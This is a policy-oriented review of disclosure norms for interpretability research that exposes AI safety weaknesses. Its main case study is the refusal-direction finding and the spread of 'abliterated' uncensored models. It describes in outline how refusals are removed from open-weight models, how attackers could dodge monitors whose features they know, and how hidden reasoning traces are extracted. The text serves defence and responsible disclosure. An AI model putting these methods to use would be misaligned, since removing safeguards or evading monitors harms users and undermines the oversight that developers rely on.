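Explanations of what happens inside a model often turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one case involving small neural networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023 one team proposed an explanation of what these networks learn. Another team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a similar sequence, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same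 behaviour and a third found each partly right. They argue that without a standard way to audit such experiments, people in fields such as medicine cannot rely on the results.

Secrecy would have made these corrections much less likely. That loss is hard to compare with the harm an attacker might do, but anyone who ignores it when deciding whether to publish will choose secrecy too often.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

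The four premises simplify a framework that Shevlane and Dafoe published in 2020 for judging whether research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe borrow the offense-defense balance from international relations, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending, and apply it to a piece of knowledge by asking how much each side gains from it.

How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. Defenders' gain depends on the same two factors, and also on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. If a technology can be misused in only one obvious way, defenders already know about it and learn nothing from a warning, but if a system has many hidden weaknesses, learning about one of them is valuable. Weaknesses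 that researchers find inside models seem closer to the hidden kind.

Publication matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They draw it as a curve, but a simple product captures the idea:

effect of publication on an attacker ≈ a × (1 − d)

The effect of publishing a finding on an attacker can be written as a(1 − d), where a is the chance that the attacker can apply the finding after reading it and d is the chance that the attacker would have obtained it anyway. With invented numbers, the effect is 0.05 for a novice (a = 0.05, d = 0), 0.72 for a competent programmer (a = 0.8, d = 0.1) and 0.10 for a leading expert (a = 1, d = 0.9), so the programmer gains most. If the paper comes with easy-to-use code, the novice's a might rise to 0.6, and the effect would rise with it. If the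 insight is so original that even the expert would have missed it, d falls towards zero and the expert gains most. What the researcher releases therefore affects which attackers benefit, as well as how many.

Examples from outside computing show when secrecy makes sense. An army that publishes the location of its land mines learns little from outsiders by doing so. Research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s is an even clearer case for secrecy, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

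### Why software norms may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws. Their main reason is that social habits, such as trusting a voice that could be imitated, are much harder to change than code.

Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that defenders can rely on detecting misuse. Grover's developers built a model that imitates fake news writers and also had a system for detecting its articles. When they filtered Grover's output through this detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Defenders may also learn nothing new from publication, since they are often large technology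 companies whose expert staff may already have had the same insight.

Some of these doubts apply to interpretability more than others. A flaw in a hosted model's safeguard is in a digital system, so the difficulty of changing social habits matters less. In this respect, the finding is closer to a software flaw than most of the research Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. Their point about detection applies more directly, because attackers who know which features a monitor reads can practise avoiding them. A large developer may well have found a weakness before an outside academic did, but if it kept that quiet, publication would inform every other developer.

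Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that phrases borrowed from computer security can carry hidden assumptions. Telling users about a flaw so that they can "make decisions for themselves" empowers them only if they have a decent option. They recommend that AI researchers seek guidance from several other fields. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), for example, keeps standard software disclosure for the flaws that AI hacking agents discover, but also proposes that publishers require a structured assessment of possible misuse, modelled on emerging practice in the life sciences.

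Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it. They left out the wider benefits of science, which they say could justify publishing even when the effect on security is negative. A negative result under their framework is therefore not enough by itself to justify withholding a paper.

### The worry about AI capabilities

AI safety researchers also have an older worry, unrelated to attackers, that publishing interpretability research could help companies build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them. They use "capabilities" for what a system can do and "alignment" for the work of making it do what people intend.

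In April 2023, two of these researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, described three ways this could happen. Interpretability might directly produce an insight that makes models more capable, inspire somebody else's insight, or give engineers tools that speed up their experiments. They found little evidence for the first. For the second, they cited two papers on more capable models whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Chan later examined one of these projects, H3, and thought it should not change people's views much in either direction.

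Hobbhahn and Chan did not find it very reassuring that interpretability had done little to improve capabilities. They thought that as interpretability gets better at making models safe, it will likely also get better at making them powerful. The tools may have had little effect on capabilities only because they were not yet good enough to have much effect on anything.

"Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?" (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) proposes deciding case by case, by comparing how much the work helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. It considers foundational insights into how neural networks function the riskiest, because they could lead to new designs or training methods. It considers techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, less risky, and further evidence for a known result, such as one more circuit, very low risk.

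Hobbhahn and Chan suggested matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a private draft to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a specialist forum, release a preprint or present it at a major conference. Each step reaches more people, and a larger share of them care mainly about capabilities. Because nobody can take back a published insight, Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to be cautious by default and to ask someone more senior when in doubt. They thought a few important publications probably account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of a major one. But they told newcomers not to worry much about a first project.

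The researchers consulted disagreed about publication. One supported publishing almost all interpretability work. Another thought the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it, since a project that would do harm if published was probably not worth starting. A third expected that reliable alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, and that such understanding would very likely also produce large gains in capabilities.

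### Soares's argument and the replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that some interpretability research might eventually need to be kept private. He expected that if the field ever advanced far enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first find serious improvements in capabilities, so researchers would need to start working in private before that happened. He supported interpretability research and wanted the field to grow. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. He would have liked a network across organisations whose members shared results freely and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy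 slows research and said he had no good solution.

One commenter replied that Soares underestimated this downside because he thought of interpretability as a search for insights. It also produces tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This is a strong objection to keeping software private, but a weaker one to withholding a single theoretical insight, which can be useful without thousands of users.

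Others objected that interpretability had no record of improving models, and that capabilities researchers would keep publishing regardless of what interpretability researchers did. Another commenter feared that if cautious people slowed down or stopped publishing, the fastest progress would come from teams that saw no danger. On the other side, a commenter suggested that as models became more expensive, developers would be less able to improve them by trial and error and might turn to interpretability for ideas.

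Later evidence gives the worry some support. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts writes that sustained study of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements. He counts this study as interpretability, but concedes that much of it may be informal analysis combined with intuition and trial and error. Someone who defines interpretability more narrowly could still say that the field has contributed little.

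It is hard to tell when Soares's condition has been met. Barez and colleagues report that the most detailed methods remain impractical for the largest models, and that researchers still debate how useful the field is for safety. This suggests interpretability has not reached the stage he had in mind. But researchers may recognise a dangerous insight only after others have built on it, when it is too late to keep it private.

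### Two separate arguments

The vulnerability argument is about specific misuse and the capabilities argument is about general insight, so either can be true without the other. Publishing a blind spot in one company's monitor could help a criminal, but it would not teach anyone how to build a more powerful model. A discovery about how networks store information might make training much cheaper without exposing a weakness in any safeguard. Someone who believes that interpretability will never do much for capabilities can therefore still want to delay a paper about the monitor.

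Vulnerabilities and general insights also call for different remedies. A researcher can withhold a vulnerability for a limited time, because it may stop mattering once the developer has fixed it, but no fix ends the concern about a general insight. Telling the developer first makes sense for a vulnerability, because the developer can repair it, but it makes the capabilities problem worse, because developers are the most able to use the insight to build a stronger model. A researcher who worries about both may have to split the paper, sending the developer a description of the weakness and withholding the wider theory.

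### Can the field stay open if some papers do not?

Barez and colleagues call responsible disclosure "essential" and advise researchers to weigh the harm a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour could do, and to withhold it when warranted. Before releasing a detailed analysis of how a deployed model fails, researchers should work with its developer to fix the problem. But Barez and colleagues don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself. They see it as a challenge for deploying and evaluating the research responsibly. Openness lets outsiders examine results, repeat experiments and discover failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

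The two positions are compatible if withholding is rare and limited to particular details. Researchers can publish their methods, negative results and most of their findings while delaying a few analyses of safeguards in use. Software security works in much the same way, since an embargo on one flaw does not stop anyone from studying flaws in general.

They fit less well when it comes to checking results. Mistakes could do the most damage in the analyses that Barez and colleagues would sometimes withhold, so those analyses most need independent scrutiny. In their own example from group operations, three teams improved an explanation by correcting one another in public. If a researcher withholds an analysis of a refusal circuit, somebody outside the developer should still check it, or the developer may rely on an explanation that nobody has tested.

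Barez and colleagues do not say when withholding is "warranted", and their advice to work with the developer assumes that the developer can fix the problem, after which the research can be published. But developers cannot fix some weaknesses, such as those in copies of an open-weight model already in circulation. An exception meant for a few papers could then keep some of the field's most important safety findings unpublished indefinitely. In such cases researchers have to choose between withholding and the openness that Barez and colleagues defend. Openness should usually take priority unless the finding gives attackers substantial new help in causing severe harm.

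## The refusal direction: what followed publication

Researchers who publish a weakness usually have to guess how much it will help attackers. For the refusal direction, more than two years of evidence can replace some of that guesswork. People used the finding far more widely than its discoverers expected, even though fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could already remove refusals.

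### The 2024 paper

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a harmful request. They announced the result in April 2024 in a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

The researchers had planned to find the circuit behind refusals. Activation patching gave them a rough outline of it but little insight, so they looked instead for a single feature that many different harmful requests would activate. If one existed, erasing it should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

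Both predictions held in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested the first with 100 harmful requests, checking each answer for stock refusal phrases and using a separate model to classify it as safe or unsafe. They tested the second with 128 harmless requests. When they asked for five books about machine learning, the altered model replied that listing them would be unethical. These results are causal evidence, but the researchers did not claim to know what the direction represents, and thought it might correspond to "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

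The researchers also found a way to alter a downloaded model permanently so that it stopped refusing, without further training and with little effect on its other abilities. In the ethics section of the preview post, they asked whether publishing this was "net good". They argued that fine-tuning on harmful examples was already a well-known and cheap way to undo a model's safety training. Their method was simpler and cheaper, but not the first. Every model they studied also had a public version without safety training. They concluded that disclosure did not introduce new risk, which amounts to rejecting the uplift premise in the case for withholding. They hoped the result would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and lead to safeguards that were harder to remove.

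The ethics section does not mention warning the models' developers beforehand. The researchers published a runnable demonstration alongside the post.

### More than one direction

Later work has revised the claim in the paper's title. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined eleven categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Some concerned safety, such as requests for help with a crime. Others covered tasks the model was unable to do, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treated the model as a person with a body.

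They found a direction for each category and compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0, so the directions were related but distinct. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

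Removing the safety-related direction caused safety refusals to collapse, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Refusal therefore has more parts than the 2024 paper implied. The weakness the paper disclosed was still real, because safety refusals are the ones that keep users from getting harmful help.

*Minionese* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that had already complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model's internal activity can still mark a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed the refusal. A company hosting a model could build a monitor on that signal, but someone who has deliberately removed the refusals from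 a private copy has no reason to run one.

### How far the modified models spread

Removing the refusal direction soon became popular under the name "abliteration". In a later comment on the preview post, a supervisor of the project counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each.

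Counting models by name misses those that people altered in other ways. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, meaning those without proper content filters or ethical safeguards. Few models come with clear documentation of this, so the researchers traced the models and datasets each one derived from, and trained a classifier to infer from related models whether unlabelled ones were uncensored. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a later period and uses a narrower definition.

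| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to March 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts | Any model that lacks safeguards | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, with copies, mergers and related datasets |
| Total | 11,598 models | 12,360 entries, including 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Check on accuracy | A sample of 84 models, all confirmed as uncensored | No human check of the automated labels |

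Most entries in both studies are compressed copies, which people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. The totals are therefore a better measure of how available these models are than of how many times somebody removed a safeguard.

The broader definition also inflates the download figures. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model. Its developer released it without moderation mechanisms, so nobody had to remove any, and its downloads can't be attributed to research on refusal.

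10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud, hacking and writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous, because their functions could also serve legitimate purposes. 10a Labs made these judgements with an automated classifier and did not measure how often it was right.

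### What defenders built

The supervisor wrote that the paper inspired at least some research in every frontier laboratory. Much of the published defensive work retrains a model so that it still refuses when someone interferes with its internal activity. This can work well, but developers have to repeat it for each new version, at considerable cost.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that needs less computation. To remove the refusal direction, an attacker has to estimate it from the model's internal activity. The defence corrupts that estimate by modifying a small number of neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When a harmful request arrives, these neurons add a large decoy signal at right angles to the true refusal direction. The attacker's estimate then points mostly at the decoy, and removing it leaves the refusals in place.

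The researchers used optimisation to choose decoys that would keep the model refusing harmful requests, leave its behaviour on harmless ones unchanged, and make a simulated attack fail. They also had to reward refusal from the first word, because otherwise the model could pass the test by agreeing to help and then refusing mid-sentence. One run takes about two minutes on a single AI processor and costs 30 to 450 times less than the retraining methods they compared it with.

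On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the standard attack got compliant answers to 85 per cent of harmful requests without the defence and 1.8 per cent with it. The defence kept the figure below 10 per cent across six model families. An automated tool that tries many variations did better, but the defence cut its best result from 88.7 to 18 per cent. Attackers who knew about the decoys and adapted to them reached 65 per cent in the worst case, compared with 58 per cent for the best retrained model. The decoys are therefore far more reliable against a standard script than against an attacker who studies the defence.

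Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker has never had the undefended original and does not fine-tune the model. They justify this by arguing that public abliteration tools are the easy route and the one most people take. But even if the decoy worked perfectly, a determined attacker would only have to go back to fine-tuning, as before April 2024.

Other groups are working on similar defences. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), which appeared about a month earlier, edits a finished model's weights to obscure the refusal direction. It made two models much more robust. One lost almost no usefulness, and the other lost a moderate amount. *INSEP* (2026) presents another defence, meant to make the refusal direction hard to isolate, and lists the attacks that the developers of earlier defences used to test them. Those attacks differ from one defence to another, so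 ranking the defences by their published success rates is risky.

### What did publication cause?

The first evidence for low uplift is that new uncensored models had been multiplying on Hugging Face since April 2023, a year before the preview post. Lin and colleagues report growth from 42 to 872 new models between that month and March 2025. Among the models whose method they could identify, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from abliteration. Training and fine-tuning had a head start, so the comparison favours them, but it shows that people who wanted such models did not need the 2024 paper.

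Abliteration, the new method, did not work better than fine-tuning. In tests with 55 harmful prompts, a sample of fine-tuned models answered about 78 per cent without refusing, and a sample of abliterated models answered about 68 per cent. The paper's contribution, if any, was to reduce the money, time and skill needed to remove refusals.

The counter-argument is that such reductions in effort matter a great deal, and the strongest evidence for it comes from a later tool. According to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals took working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a free program built on the refusal direction reduced the job to one command. People had been publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the program accounted for roughly half of the new models. The number of people who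 had ever published such a model rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Users of the program were more likely than people who fine-tuned to publish more than one model.

The supervisor of the 2024 project had not expected any of this. In a comment beneath the preview post, the supervisor recalls thinking that publication was clearly fine because anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, and one such person could supply everybody else. "I was wrong on that one," the supervisor writes, because there was real demand for something easier and cheaper, especially among hobbyists with little computing power. Other people's software libraries and tutorials helped too. The supervisor still believes that uncensored open models would have been available either way, and that the effect on the research field outweighs the other effects.

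These positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the number of models from the number of people who can misuse one. Someone who wants harmful help needs only one capable model without safeguards, and such models were available before the paper. Another thousand may add variety, or newer and more capable versions, without adding many users. 10a Labs found that new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the one-command program existed, and the acceleration coincided with improvements in a service that makes models easy to install. Making the models easier to run seems to have mattered more for applications than making them easier to produce.

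About nineteen months passed between the preview post and the program's first month of use. This delay before the surge also fits the view that a ready-made tool offers more uplift than a paper. But the program depended on the paper's idea, so its effects cannot be entirely separated from the decision to publish.

None of this shows what would have happened if the researchers had not published. That depends on how soon somebody else would have found the same method, and there are reasons to think it would not have been long. The preview post cites several groups that had worked on related directions in 2023. One had extracted a refusal direction but failed to get past refusals in free-form answers. The supervisor considered it standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to single directions. But nobody can say whether another group would have needed two months or two years to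 find the method, or whether it would have published a demonstration.

If output had stayed at 89 models a month, people would have published about 400 originals in the period after the program's release instead of about 1,500. But output might well have risen anyway as developers released more models to modify. For a fifth of the originals, 10a Labs' data doesn't indicate how they were made. Neither study measures harm, which would require knowing what people did with the models and whether they would otherwise have used another one.

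On this evidence, publication probably helped determined attackers little but helped hobbyists a good deal, and some of those hobbyists made modified models available to less skilled people. The researchers were right that the capability already existed, but they gave too little weight to how much easier they were making it to use.

### What notice could have achieved for existing copies

If the researchers had told the developers privately and waited before posting, the delay would have made almost no difference for copies that people had already downloaded. *The ATOM Report* (2026) records more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. One user can account for many downloads, so this is not a count of separate copies, but it gives an idea of how widely the files have been distributed.

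Reaching everyone who held a copy of the model would not have solved the problem either, because attackers have no reason to update theirs. Customers of companies that run the model on their own servers cannot carry out this attack, because they cannot change the weights. An update would therefore not reduce misuse even if every honest user installed it. The decoy defence has the same limit, since anyone who holds the undefended original can keep using it.

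Hosting sites can act against copies on their own pages, but they have done so sparingly. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked only about 17 per cent of the uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. Removing a model at its source does not remove the copies that others have already repackaged. Hugging Face removed one account that had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere. Three accounts had produced 52 per cent of all the compressed copies, so action against a few large redistributors would affect more of the supply than pursuing individual producers.

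Private notice could have helped with unreleased models, though realistically it could have given developers at most a few weeks' warning before the next release. They might have used that time to test the next model against the method, try to harden it, or reconsider publishing its weights. Waiting for a proven repair would have taken much longer. The decoy defence came more than two years after the preview post, from researchers responding to a published attack, and it still does not protect against fine-tuning.

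## Notifying developers before publication

Developers could not have recalled the open-weight copies already in circulation even if they had been warned privately about the refusal direction, but advance notice can help much more with a hosted model. Whoever finds a weakness has to work out which organisations can act on it, find someone there who will read the report, and decide whether to accept the submission terms.

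### Whom to tell

The finder should normally tell the model's developer first. The developer knows which safeguards depend on the affected part of the model, and it can repeat the experiment on the version its customers use. But other companies may have built products on the same model, and Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that companies often don't tell the public when they put general-purpose models into prominent products. The finder therefore can't easily list everyone who would benefit from a report.

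Whom researchers notify can depend on who is able to act, as a study from outside interpretability shows. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. Before releasing any materials, the researchers notified the providers of every model they had tested, as well as the makers of four browser agents and two vendors of detectors. They sent a defence with each notice, so even companies that could not change the underlying model had something to try.

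*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies models that recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names and publish malicious code under it. The author first sent a list of such names to the security team of PyPI, a registry of Python packages, and to the security company Socket, and planned to give each model provider its own results. This order makes sense because a registry can act on a list of names much sooner than a developer can retrain a model. Similarly, someone who finds that a monitor misses certain requests should tell the company that runs the monitor, even if another company trained the model.

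If a weakness affects several developers' models, each developer needs to know. Longpre and Appel report that researchers often tell only one of the affected developers. The work involved may be part of the reason. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, observe that language researchers feel pressure to repeat their experiments on more and more models, while each notice requires personal contact with the developer. Each extra recipient also increases the risk that the details will leak before a fix exists. A reasonable compromise is to notify, at the same time, all the developers whose models the finder has confirmed are affected, and to send other developers only what they need to test their own.

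Lent and colleagues consider disclosure for open-weight models an open problem, since the organisation that hosts a model may not actively maintain it. They recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the files. For a model from a small team, they suggest emailing the accompanying paper's authors or opening an issue on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page. These issues are usually public, so it is safer to use one only to ask for a private contact. If the developer no longer exists, the finder can turn to a CERT or another trusted group.

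Hosting platforms may also need to be told when a weakness exposes data they hold. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to recover reasoning that hosted models are supposed to keep hidden. The researchers used it on material from public datasets and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords. Before publishing, they gave preliminary findings to the affected model providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so that these companies could reduce the immediate risk to the people whose data was exposed.

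### Transluce's rules and exceptions

Transluce answers many of these questions in its August 2026 policy. By default, it warns developers first about security vulnerabilities, particularly where there is evidence that this will reduce harm. If it reasonably believes that a vulnerability may transfer, it may also give details to other developers and to platforms that host the affected systems.

For behavioral flaws, which include most weaknesses in safeguards, it decides case by case, based on whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the provider is likely to make the fix before publication, and whether keeping the flaw private in the meantime would help or harm the public.

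The first of the policy's five exceptions covers information hazards, meaning information that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit if Transluce released it, such as instructions for producing dangerous biological or chemical materials. Transluce is especially willing to withhold such details when nobody could feasibly patch the flaw, as with open-weight models. It may also give a developer more specific information than it gives the public.

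The exception for evaluation integrity allows Transluce to withhold some evidence, such as some of the prompts that expose a flaw. Transluce tries to give developers representative examples that they can reproduce. But a developer that had every example could block those exact prompts and appear to have solved the problem, so Transluce needs unseen prompts to test the fix. An interpretability researcher who finds a weak monitor could do the same by giving the developer half of the requests it misses and testing the new version on the other half.

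Transluce may also give no advance notice to developers that don't cooperate. These developers either have a record of retaliating against researchers or lack a reasonable disclosure policy that offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules. This exception protects Transluce and gives developers a reason to treat finders decently. However, it could harm users, who did not choose the developer's policy and would remain exposed to a weakness that the company learned of only when the public did. A finder who fears retaliation could instead report through a CERT, whose form allows anonymous reports.

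Binding agreements are a fourth reason to depart from the usual practice. A developer may require Transluce to sign a non-disclosure agreement before giving it privileged access to a system, and the agreement may prevent Transluce from following its own policy. Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. This exception is likely to matter more in interpretability than in other kinds of testing, because outsiders need the developer's permission to see a hosted model's activations, and the developer can attach conditions.

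Under the last exception, Transluce may remove sensitive personal information it comes across during an evaluation. This is necessary in cases like the study of hidden reasoning, where publishing the passwords as evidence would have harmed the people whose data had already leaked.

Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent AI evaluations. Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. When the policy is published, developers know what to expect and outsiders can hold the evaluator to it. But a university researcher who happens to find a weakness while studying how models work may not think of the project as an evaluation, and may never have written such a policy.

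### How often researchers give notice

Researchers who study the security of language models seem to rarely notify developers before publication, or at least rarely report doing so. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences, published between 2019 and 2024. They looked for any mention of coordinated disclosure in the sections where researchers would normally put it, then searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They found no clear statement in any of the papers that the researchers had told a developer before publication. In 41 of the papers, the researchers did not discuss ethics.

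Some of these researchers may have given notice without mentioning it. Others had nobody to notify because they had trained the model themselves. Many used older open-weight models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were no longer state of the art, although Google and Meta still distributed official versions. Even the researchers who studied newer proprietary models did not say whether they had contacted the developer. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers state in the paper whether coordinated disclosure took place and how they decided what to make public.

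Nobody appears to have done a similar survey of interpretability papers, but individual examples show that practice varies. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, December 2025) used interpretability tools to study a weakness in the safeguards of several companies' models. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers told safety teams at multiple frontier laboratories well before publication, worked closely with them, and sent advance copies to everyone who might be affected. They aimed to ensure that mitigations were "considered or in place" before the public heard of the weakness, which falls short of a promise to wait for a fix. The statement does not name the laboratories or describe what they changed.

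The *NeuroStrike* (2025) researchers, who studied individual neurons that safeguards depend on, also notified the organisations whose models were directly affected and gave them enough detail to verify the weakness. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of how single neurons control refusal and other behaviour, does not mention notifying developers in its ethics section. It tests only open-weight models and argues that the added risk is limited because anyone using the method needs direct access to a model's weights and activations. It also offers a measure of robustness that a model's owner can compute and try to improve.

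This reasoning resembles the case the discoverers of the refusal direction made for publishing, and neither argument justifies leaving the developer uninformed, even if publication carries little risk. Sending an email takes little effort, and the developer may still be able to protect its next release.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) presents a tool that examines whether a model's refusals of biological requests are backed by its internal activity. The researchers found no new vulnerability and published their results openly, because ordinary testing would reveal the same behaviour. But they recommend telling the developer before publishing if someone later uses the tool to find a new mechanism that an attacker could exploit, such as a feature they could suppress to disable refusals.

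Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a similar argument in *ADVERSA*, a study of models' behaviour rather than their internals. He tried to get past the safeguards of hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and some attempts succeeded. He notified none of the companies, arguing that the general strategies were already widely known and that he had identified "no novel technical vulnerability".

Novelty is a sensible test for public disclosure, since repeating what everyone knows does little harm. It works less well for private notice, because a developer may know that a type of weakness exists without knowing that its latest model still has it. Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the prompts were useful enough to attackers to withhold, they would probably have been of some use to the companies too. Sending them would have taken little time compared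 with the experiments.

### Where to send a report

A finder who wants to notify a developer may have no obvious place to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40 per cent ran bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports, and about 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies provided only a contact address or something similar.

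Only 8 per cent of companies that supply the models themselves lacked a channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine-learning platforms. An interpretability researcher should therefore usually be able to reach the developer of a major model, but may struggle to reach the companies that use it.

Having several channels can be confusing too. Many AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues spoke to for *FLARE-AI* did not know which channels existed, and some developers had two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. The paper also compared twelve reporting systems, of which only three allowed anonymous reports, nine provided for public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

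The forms also ask for different things. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of AI security incidents, has 53. Only CERT's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has gone public or is about to, although the people who receive reports said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the finder accessed it, because one model may run in many products. Most forms ask only for the model's name or rely on the finder to volunteer these details.

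Even an established reporting channel may not suit researchers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* describes an attempt to warn npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and its support site directed such reports to a bounty programme that the author considered unsuited to academic disclosure.

Companies may also receive a report and do little about it. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems about a weakness, received little response, and found that most did not fix it at the time. Providers responded better to the second report of the hidden-reasoning weakness. A researcher named Green had disclosed the underlying problem in May 2026 and said that the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes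 how its team later sent the providers full technical details and early results from their scans. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. Proof that real passwords had leaked may have persuaded the companies, though they may already have been working on a fix.

### Reaching every affected developer

In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* (2023), Anthropic said that AI developers needed a process for disclosing significant risks, and ways to reduce them, directly to each other. It compared this to coordinated disclosure in software and said it was piloting the process with other AI laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody yet knew the best practices and promised to share what it learned with governments and other laboratories.

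Such a process would help with mechanisms that recur across models. A company that discovered one in its own model could warn other companies without waiting for an outsider to find it. But it would also give its competitors free research and admit that its own product had a weakness. Three years later, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

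In a 2025 post, Longpre and Appel proposed an independent body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to take over this work. The post summarised a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. A finder would send the centre one standard report, and the centre would pass it to the developers, data providers and hosting platforms concerned. In the report, the finder would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the finder would also give statistics on how often they appear.

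That format suits an interpretability finding once someone has shown its effect on a model's behaviour. It is less suitable when the effects are still uncertain, because the finder may not know which policy the model might violate or how often. A coordination centre for interpretability would need staff who could read such a report and judge which other models were likely to share the mechanism. It would also be an attractive target because it would hold details of many unfixed weaknesses.

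*FLARE-AI* puts part of the idea into practice without a central body. A finder completes one online form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software turns the answers into a report that other software can read and suggests who should receive it. The finder can then send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, or download it without sending it to anyone. By default the software does not store reports, which avoids creating a central collection that attackers could steal.

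Longpre and colleagues developed the reporting form with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, CERT and others, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Although it makes reporting easier for the finder, companies can still leave reports unread or flaws unfixed.

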